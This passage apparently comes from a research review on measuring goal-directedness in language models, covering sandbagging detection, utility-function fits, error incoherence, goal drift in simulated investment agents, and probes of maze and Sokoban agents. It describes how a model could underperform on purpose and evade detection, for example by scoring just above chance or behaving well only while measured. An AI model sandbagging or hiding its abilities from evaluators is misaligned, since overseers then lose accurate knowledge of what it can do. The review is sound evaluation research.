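Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than the whole task. They argue that their results support this, because otherwise the models would either have been fully goal-directed or have done worse only because of the longer context, and neither happened. If the other explanations fail, the results do suggest that the models used less of their ability on the whole task than on the parts, but not that they used all of it on the parts. A GD of 0.9 is better understood as effort on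 the whole task relative to effort on the subtasks. The researchers also revised their prompts and test formats to reduce the problem, which probably helps with ordinary carelessness.

It would help less with *sandbagging*, or strategic underperformance during an evaluation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusals on safety grounds. Developers sometimes induce it to study it, but it could also emerge from a model's own learned objectives or behaviour. *GDM paper* suggests that unexpectedly low GD in an evaluation could be a warning sign of sandbagging. This would work if the model underperformed only on the whole task, but a model trying to appear harmless would have good reason to fail the subtasks as well. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes the general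 difficulty that sandbagging is relative to a capability that may itself be unknown.

Some ways of looking for hidden ability don't assume the model is cooperating. One comes from clinical neuropsychology, which uses it to detect patients who feign a disability. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 out of 100. A score of 10 or lower would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 attempts, so a person who scores that low must know many of the answers to avoid them. Similarly, a clearly negative GD would be evidence of ability. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to underperform favoured particular answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers, so this test would miss them. A cleverer model could also evade the test by aiming for a score just above chance.

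*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* takes a more direct approach by changing the network. It identifies the attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) whose connections changed most when the model was sandbagging. Switching off those heads recovered more of the hidden ability and had little effect on the model's honest performance. Estimating ability this way would make GD much harder to manipulate, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

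According to the online summary *Sandbagging*, Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 evaluation transcripts. Each transcript was graded from 0 to 10 for signs that Mythos Preview was holding back, such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. This method doesn't require an estimate of the model's ability, but the grader can only find evidence that appears in the transcript.

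### Evidence from newer models

The GD scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since replaced all eight models several times. The study also left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, because those tested often made up the environment's responses. Leading models now generally reason this way. No one appears to have published GD scores for any model released after the study.

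More recent benchmarks give hints about effort, but none estimates what each model could have achieved. *AutoLab* (2026) tested models on research and engineering problems that take hours, and found that success was best predicted by how persistently an agent kept testing and revising its work. Claude Opus 4.6 did best by a wide margin, while most of the other frontier models stopped too early or used up their budget without submitting anything. Persistence might have caused that success, but an agent that keeps finding improvements also has more reason to continue. The forum post *your agents are not time aware* adds that agents struggle to follow deadlines, and that current evaluations do not test how well agents judge when to stop.

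*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 models on 77 long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the most, 37. The paper concludes that the tasks are hard partly because models must keep working productively over time and turn partial solutions into finished ones. Everitt and colleagues found the same pattern in their tasks with blocks, but a model that tried hard and was bad at chaining steps together would show it too.

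Single cases can be just as ambiguous. *InnovatorBench* (2025) describes an agent whose training run needed about 10 hours. The agent knew it had roughly 21 hours left, but it stopped the run to look for a more efficient method and got a worse result. The paper calls this impatience, but it could equally be a misjudgment by an agent that was trying hard.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) comes closest to measuring unused resources directly. The researchers hid task solutions where agents might find them, then counted how often the agents found a solution and how often they used it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents found the solution in more than 90% of runs but used it in at most 6.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they found it in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%.

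The solutions helped agents that used them. When they were available, the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld, where it almost never used them. The researchers conclude that agents have trouble integrating what they notice into their reasoning. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, ignoring an available resource counts against a model's goal-directedness. But some agents may have ignored the solutions because using a ready-made answer looked like cheating, and counting how often agents used the solutions can't distinguish that from a lack of effort.

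## How consistently language models choose and act

GD depends on an estimate of what a model could have achieved, and a model that holds back can make that estimate too low. Some researchers have instead measured consistency, which doesn't require this estimate. If a single goal drives a model's behaviour, the model should rank outcomes the same way however the question is posed, its failures should be in a consistent direction, and it should keep pursuing the goal throughout a long task. But consistency can also have more mundane causes, and a consistency score is useful for measuring goal-directedness only if it can rule them out.

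### Choices between pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function could summarise the preferences of 18 open-weight and five proprietary models. They put together 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

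They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of choice in which the utility of each outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose every variance is 0.5 and the means for a horse, a kayak and $10 are 2, 1 and 0. The formula predicts that the model picks the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the kayak over the $10 equally often, and the horse over the $10 98% of the time. If the model kept the first two preferences but preferred the $10 to the horse, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of means could fit all three.

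The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fitted model has only 1,000 adjustable numbers for predicting the choices between them, so it could fit poorly, unlike a utility function that rewards a system for whatever it does. Mazeika and colleagues queried some of the pairs, favouring those with similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons, and checked the model's predictions on comparisons they had left out of the fit.

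The predictions became steadily more accurate as models got larger. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer circular ones. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences among three outcomes 25% of the time, while the largest models had them less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on gambles. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 should equal the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. The gap between the utility models gave a gamble and this kind of average was smaller in larger models. This was also true when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

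### What a consistent ranking shows

A program that always picks the option with the longer description never has circular preferences, and a utility function fits its choices perfectly. The same is true of any rule that scores each option separately and picks the one with the higher score. A good fit shows that a model ranks the options, but not that the ranking is about outcomes or that the model does anything to bring about the top-ranked outcome.

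The results on gambles make it unlikely that the models follow a rule as crude as choosing by length. They are weaker evidence against a rule such as "pick whatever sounds better", since a 50% chance of $100 presumably sounds about half as good as a certain $100.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes altered how GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini rank outcomes. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options, and placed the question after long extracts from software projects. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, which is good evidence that the rankings aren't accidents of formatting. But most of the changes don't affect how the outcome is described, and even translation usually preserves features such as the description's length. A harder test would describe the same outcome in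 flattering and unflattering ways, for example as a treatment that saves nine patients in ten or one that loses one in ten.

When preferences were weak, the order of the options affected the choice. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that label. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a learned way to express indifference. As evidence, they show that utilities fit much better after averaging over both orders. This is weak evidence, because the fitted model has no term for position, so removing the effect of position would improve the fit whatever caused that effect. The car example is more persuasive, though GPT-4o would give the same answers if it had a slight preference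 but a habit of answering "A" overrode it.

The preferences a model expresses can depend heavily on the character it plays. For a comparison with political views, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The ranking the model gives without such an instruction may likewise belong to the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to portray. That character could still matter a great deal if it is the one that acts, but its ranking would not be evidence that the network has the same goal under every prompt.

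### From stated preferences to decisions

Nearly all of this evidence consists of stated preferences. To get closer to decisions, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and counted how often the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. This share grew with scale and passed 60% for the largest models. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the utilities failed to predict a sizeable minority of answers. The answers are also still statements, so a model that named the most famous painting both here and in the questions used to fit the utilities would score well without any disposition to rescue it.

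In the best-known finding, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny valuing one nationality above another if asked directly. They fitted the utility of *N* lives in each country with the curve a · ln N + b, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. Because the curves are logarithmic, small differences in utility become large ratios of lives. If a tenfold increase in lives adds 0.5 to the utility, an error of 0.15 in the gap between two curves changes the exchange rate by a factor of two. The direction of the bias is therefore more believable than its size, and we can't infer from either how GPT-4o would allocate real medicine.

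Mazeika and colleagues also looked for preferences about means to an end. They set up 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that differ in how likely they are to lead to a good outcome rather than a bad one, such as 70% and 20%. Larger models valued the starting situations more closely in line with the expected value of their outcomes. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They take these results as a sign of goal-directed planning. But a model that had learned to rate hard work highly, because good things usually follow it in the training text, would give the same two results without looking ahead.

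### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Another way to measure consistency is to give a model the same task many times and compare its mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether capable systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving in ways that serve no goal. They divide a model's error into two parts:

mean squared error = (average answer − target)² + variance of the answers

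The first part is the squared *bias*, which measures how far off the model is on average. The variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. (It has nothing to do with the coherence score that Xu and Rivera gave to policies.) With a target of 10:

| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
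|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10, 16, 10, 16 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues calculate bias and variance from the probabilities a model gives the options. They average the model's log-probabilities over many attempts to get its typical answer. The bias is the error of the typical answer, and the variance is the average distance of single attempts from it. Suppose a question has two options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in half of its attempts and 0.1 in the rest. The average error is 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 is variance, so incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is 0.42. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.3 every time has the same average error and an incoherence of 0.

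They usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix.

### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

The clearest result is that, on every task, models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions generally take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question by whether they used more or less reasoning than the median. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

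The forum post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this comparison. Perhaps only a few of the possible answers to a question have a short, plausible argument in their favour, while more have a long one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. This explanation weakens the claim that long reasoning makes a model less coherent, but the correlation remains, and that is enough for predicting how a model will fail.

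Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, except for Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it more. In an experiment with o4-mini on science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same. In the last row of the table above, averaging nine independent attempts would cut the variance from 9 to 1 and incoherence from 0.5 to 0.1, without changing the network or any goal it may have.

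Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest group of questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that repeatedly steps downhill on a mathematical surface until it reaches the lowest point. As those networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. But each network only learned to output the optimiser's next step from the optimiser's current position. It may have copied those steps without learning an objective, much as the lookup table copies the planner.

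On SWE-bench, each attempt is scored as a list of tests passed or failed, with a target of passing them all. If the model's code passes a test with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is therefore *p*, the pass rate. An agent that never passes the test has an incoherence of 0 on it, even if its code fails in a new way each time. Higher incoherence on longer runs shows that more of the error comes from tests the agent sometimes passes, not that its failures became more erratic.

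### The dispute over misalignment

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They think this makes studying badly chosen training goals, which would produce consistent errors even in a capable model, relatively more important.

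In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, while a very capable model with a tiny total error is highly incoherent by this measure if most of that error is scatter. He also argued that most of the experiments showed incoherence staying level or falling as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions.

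One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on RobertM's post, conceding that the term had caused confusion. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. The author agreed that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent, but defended the conclusion about size, noting that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. One of those two is a survey of people's opinions about animals, organisations and AI models, and the other is the toy optimiser, so neither involves a language model doing an ordinary task.

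The author's answer on risk is stronger. AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error, but not to change its composition, so the kinds of error that will remain are worth studying. Another commenter argued that the composition might matter because a competent system with the wrong objective usually gains nothing by acting at random, so it should fail in the same way each time. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. There are exceptions, since the best strategy in many games is to be unpredictable.

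RobertM also complained that the paper comes close to assuming that models won't be deceptive. The author answered that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Elsewhere, RobertM wrote that deceptive models could look friendly and incoherent while being measured. RobertM seems right about this, because the formula only covers errors made during the test, and a model that waits until the test is over to misbehave makes none of the relevant ones.

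Another forum post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single incoherence score mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Low scores can also have different causes. A system that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, but the answer could come from a goal, a false belief, a misread question or a program that can only print "C", so low incoherence doesn't establish that a system has a goal.

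### Keeping to a goal through a long task

A model might answer one-off questions consistently and still lose track of its goal over a hundred steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this with a simulated investment firm. The model manages a portfolio, and its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it) tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is a quarter of a year, in which the model sees new prices and can buy and sell stocks. Each stock suits one of the two goals, so every purchase shows which goal the model is pursuing.

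In one version, the model faces 30 steps of pressure. Clients and staff email it to complain about the fund's direction, and news articles praise competitors that do the opposite. None of these messages directly tells it to change its goal. In another version, the system prompt tells the model to pursue the other goal first, as a means to its main one, and to switch to the main one once the fund reaches a threshold. The researchers then watch the next ten steps, with or without added pressure.

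They calculate drift relative to a baseline run, in which the model starts with no portfolio and nobody pressures it:

- **Drift through actions** is the share of the available budget that the model invests in line with its main goal in the baseline run, minus the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, drift is 0.2.
- **Drift through inaction** applies after a switch. It is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that served the temporary goal, minus the same share in the baseline run. If the shares are 30% and 5%, drift is 0.25.

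The researchers set negative scores to 0 before averaging over 20 pairs of runs, which pushes small averages upwards. If a model's share were 10 points above the baseline in half of the pairs and 10 points below it in the rest, its average drift score would be 0.05, even though its average difference from the baseline would be 0.

### Drift in four models from 2024

The system prompt had a large effect on drift. When it only stated the goal of maximising profits, drift through actions under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models. With emissions as the goal, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" cut drift significantly in every case. With the plainer prompt and profits as the goal, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted further than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The more capable models may have inferred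 that a firm whose clients keep complaining about pollution would want its manager to listen, in which case their drift would reflect a judgement about what the employer wants rather than a failure to hold on to a goal.

The models ranked differently when they had to switch back from a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps with the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost perfectly even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens of text, and showed no drift through actions in any of 240 runs. Every model drifted more after a longer temporary phase. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

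Arike and colleagues then tested whether the models drifted because the system prompt was too far back in the text. They replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated until the text was equally long. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance alone is a poor explanation. Next they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with meaningless strings. A model that copied this pattern would stop trading, which gives the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies and tended to be higher in the models that had drifted most before.

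They conclude that models drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but acknowledge that most of the correlations were not statistically significant and that this experiment is only suggestive. The experiment may also test something slightly different, because a model that answers nonsense with nonsense no longer pursues any goal, while a drifting investor still pursues the old one.

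If the explanation is right, a model can get a *low* score under pressure just by repeating what it did in the previous quarter. Arike and colleagues make this point to explain why switching was harder than resisting pressure, since copying gets in the way when the model has to switch. A low score is therefore much evidence that the goal itself guides the model only in the switching test.

### Newer models and inherited drift

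Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They changed the score so that it describes the portfolio at one moment and can return to 0 if the model recovers:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (amount in right stocks − amount in wrong stocks) / total budget

A portfolio with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. One held entirely in cash scores 0.5.

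All the newer models had essentially no drift over 30 steps under pressure alone with a very explicit prompt. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered. When the inherited record included a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had done.

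So a model can state its goal correctly and still not follow it. In the earlier study, models' stated goals matched their drift scores quite well. GPT-4o mini usually named a wrong or mixed goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one. That agreement evidently doesn't hold in general, which is a reason for caution about any measure that relies on models' stated preferences.

Some of the shortfall came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the whole budget included stocks already held. A habit of obeying the system prompt over the user only partly explains which models resist drift. When Menon and colleagues had the user contradict the system prompt, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it was among the models most prone to drift.

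They also changed the goal by editing the system prompt halfway through a run, leaving the model's earlier trades in view. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally carried on as before, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. From their trades alone, the models that carried on would have seemed firmly committed to profit. The researchers can't say whether those models overlooked the new instruction or deliberately ignored it.

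In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, models recovered from inherited drift much more easily than in the trading task. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. They also mention that models may already be biased toward one of the two goals. In both studies, the model had only two goals at a time, and drift is probably harder to define when a task has many acceptable trade-offs.

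### Consistency in the comparison cases

Asking agents about their preferences could distinguish two agents that MEG cannot. The planner with the mistaken map and the agent that wants warmth both walk to the warm corner, but the planner would say it prefers cheese to warmth if asked. This works only if the agents can answer questions and do so honestly, since a warmth-seeker that hides its goal would also say it prefers cheese.

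Repeated attempts can't distinguish these two, because both end up in the same wrong place every time, so their incoherence is 0. They can distinguish the warmth-seeker from the able agent that makes little effort, which GD could not do, provided that the low-effort agent goes in a different direction each time. A clumsy agent that tries hard would also finish in different places. The random agent's score depends on where the cheese is. If it is equally likely to finish on any of five squares in a row, its incoherence is 1 with the cheese in the middle and 0.33 with the cheese at one end. The planner and the lookup table make no errors on their grid, so both scores are undefined (zero divided by zero).

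Over a long run, the lookup table sticks to its goal most reliably, since pressure can't change a stored move. Switching goals is the better test. If both agents were told halfway through to go to the warm corner instead, a planner that takes instructions could work out a new route, while a table that stores only the moves towards the cheese would keep heading for the cheese. A table that also stored moves for the new instruction would pass too.

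## Comparing behaviour with what is encoded inside the model

A lookup table with enough entries can pass any particular behavioural test, so some researchers also look inside the network. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, the open-weight model they tested in mazes. They scored its moves, then trained probes on its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read information from those numbers, such as which square contains the goal.

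Probes might help identify the planner with a mistaken map. If an experimenter could recover an agent's map, they could work out the best moves on that map and compare them with what the agent does. The planner's moves would be wrong on the true grid but right on its own map. The warmth-seeker's map has the cheese in the right place, so its moves would be wrong on both. A random agent's moves would match any map only by chance.

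### Moves in the mazes

Arghal and colleagues generated 300 mazes in five sizes, with wall densities ranging from an open room to a maze without loops. The model received each maze as a grid of text symbols and was instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

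The researchers used the model's "low" reasoning setting, because otherwise it did not finish reasoning about large, dense mazes even with 10,000 tokens. Some of the errors may therefore come from too little reasoning. A decline in performance on harder mazes is also weak evidence about the mechanism, since a planner with limited capacity and a set of imperfect rules would both do worse on them.

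Next, they reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, so they concluded that the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But the test only detects a consistent change across many mazes. A model that is better at going right than left would do better on some mazes than on their mirror images, but these differences would cancel out if the goal was to the right as often as to the left in the original mazes. Even a model with no such bias could be following a rule like "head for the goal and go around walls", which works equally well in mirrored mazes.

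### A key with no door

In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless, in the maze. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

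Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not consistently suppress this association in favour of the goal in the prompt. If so, the detours come from a learned rule, "collect keys", which the model applies even when a key is useless. A bundle of heuristics would produce such detours, unlike a planner whose only aim was to reach the goal. But the model ignored the key in most runs, and 97% of its moves in those mazes were optimal, so any such rule has limited influence.

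The prompt could also explain the detours. It included a description of how keys and doors work, emphatic instructions that the model must pick up the key before opening the door, and a note at each step on whether the model was carrying a key. A planner that wrongly expected a door would fetch the key, and so would one that slightly valued keys for their own sake. If the model still made detours when the instructions didn't mention keys, training would be the more likely cause.

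The 75% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If the key and the goal lie in opposite directions, nearly every wrong move goes towards the key, whatever caused it. For the mazes with two routes, the paper doesn't report how often the model took the same route when there was no key on it.

### Reading a map from the activations

To recover the model's map, Arghal and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The probe's predictions for all the squares form a decoded map.

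On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of the squares correctly, while a linear probe classified 39.1% correctly. The researchers infer that the model encodes the maze non-linearly. But the linear probe could hardly have succeeded even if the encoding were simple, because it adds separate contributions from the activations and the square's coordinates. The activations contribute the same amount for every square in a maze, and a square's coordinates contribute the same amount in every maze, so the probe cannot represent a fact such as "in this maze, the goal is in column 4 of row 7". Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

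The more flexible probe recovered an approximate map of the maze. It labelled the goal's square correctly 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guess was within two squares of the goal on average. It identified walls less reliably. After the model had reasoned, the probe's overall accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model had shifted from representing the maze to choosing a move.

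A decodable map of the maze shows that the model carries forward some information from the prompt, but not that it compares outcomes. A simple rule such as "head for the goal" would also need some of this information, namely the positions of the agent and the goal, which the probe recovers best. Planning a route also requires the walls. The probe recovers these less well, but the model may still use them, since it can look back at the prompt while it reasons.

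The researchers also trained probes to predict the distance to the goal, and these were off by about three steps on average. Distance is closer to what a planner needs, because in these mazes a shorter distance means a better position. But to choose a move by comparing outcomes, the model would need the distance from each square it could move to, and the probes predicted only the distance from its current square.

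### Do the wrong moves make sense on the decoded map?

Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right on the decoded map. This share was 88.4% in the mazes with the fewest walls and 37.4% in the densest. They conclude that a substantial fraction of the model's failures may come from an inaccurate map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

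If the model planned on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the true grid. In fact they fit it worse, since 86.9% of moves were right in the true grid. An appendix gives the reverse figure, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right in the true grid. Combining the published figures gives this rough breakdown of all moves:

| The move was right on | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
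|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 89% | 66% |
| The decoded map only | 1% | 13% |
| The true grid only | 9% | 13% |
| Neither | 1% | 8% |

(The paper states that 91.5% of moves on the smallest grids were right on both maps, but this can't be correct, because only 90.1% were right on the decoded map.)

On the smallest grids, a move that fitted only one of the maps usually fitted the true one, but on the largest it was about equally likely to fit either. This suggests that many of the differences between the maps come from errors in the probe rather than in the model.

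The researchers trained the probe to predict what was really in each square, not what the model took to be there, which makes the two hard to separate. If a planner's internal map always put the cheese one square too far to the left, a probe trained on true positions would learn to correct the shift, and the decoded map would not show the planner's false belief.

Arghal and colleagues instead attribute the poor fit to reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions for each, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid. But they seem to have counted a move as correct if it suited any of the candidates, in which case adding candidates can only improve the fit. For example, if one possible goal is to the agent's left and another is to its right, a move in either direction counts as correct.

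The paper doesn't give a chance rate for the 57.9%. In an open room, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a random move would be right on an unrelated map about half the time. In the densest mazes, that falls to about a quarter. The reported rates of 88.4% and 37.4% are higher than these crude estimates, so the match is probably not pure coincidence.

A simple rule could also produce this result. If the cheese is three squares to the right, behind a wall that the probe misses, an agent that always heads straight for the cheese will move right. That move is wrong in the true grid but right on the decoded map, so it counts as the mistake of a planner with a mistaken map. The researchers could run such an agent through the same mazes and count how many of its wrong moves look right on the decoded maps. If the share were also about 58%, the figure would not be evidence of planning.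 Without this comparison, the study can't distinguish a planner with a mistaken map from an agent that doesn't compare outcomes.

### Reading the next few moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The network predicted all ten at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route by basing each move on the one before. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activations taken after the model had reasoned, and 41.5% from activations taken before. From the activations taken before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among four directions.

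The result after reasoning is unsurprising, because by then the model has usually settled on a move. The five-move result is more interesting, but random guessing is a weak comparison because routes contain straight stretches. If the model repeats its previous move 65% of the time, a decoder that predicts the next move with 41.5% accuracy and simply repeats that prediction for the other four will get all five right 7.4% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the model went straight, so it's unclear how much of the 7.3% five-move accuracy reflects a plan.

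A lookup table would also be a problem for this test. Its current position and stored entries determine its future moves, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could learn to predict them from the position alone, even though the table never represents a route.

### Changing the activations

The direct way to test whether a network uses some information is to change that information and see whether behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this on 7-by-7 grids with *activation patching*. They ran the model on two versions of a maze, with the agent or the goal in different places so that the best moves differed, and copied activations from one run into the other.

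Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. According to the main text, patching all layers at once changed the move only when done at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the last token before the answer, but according to the appendix, patching all layers always worked. As a check, activations were also patched between mazes with the same best move, and the model's move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

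Replacing everything the model has computed from the grid is much like showing it a different grid, and replacing everything just before the answer is much like replacing the answer. Neither replacement therefore shows that the model uses the decoded map, which came from a single layer at the end of the prompt. The smaller changes may have failed because the model stores the same information in several layers, so their failure doesn't show that the map is unused. Arghal and colleagues say that the causal link remains an open challenge.

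### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Researchers have got much further with networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. One of these networks has only 1.29 million parameters, and each part of its internal state corresponds to a square of the board. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Its training rewarded success, but nobody built a simulator or a search procedure into it.

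Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a model-free agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes had only 160 parameters each and far outperformed similar probes given the board itself, so they were probably reading information that the network had computed. The GPT-OSS-20B study reports no such comparison.

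The decoded plans ran forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until the two parts met, and they changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting.

To test whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. They added activity to the network that, according to the probes, meant "never enter this square" along the short route and "go this way" at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% when they used random probes. They got it to push a box along the longer route in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% with random probes.

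Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that information can be easy to read from a network but hard to use for steering it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they used probes to predict the directions of both the boxes and the agent on harder levels. The agent probe scored 72 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but using it to edit the activations changed the agent's move as intended only 7% of the time. The box probe scored 86, and its edits worked 49% of the time. A map decoded from GPT-OSS-20B might likewise have little influence on the model's moves.

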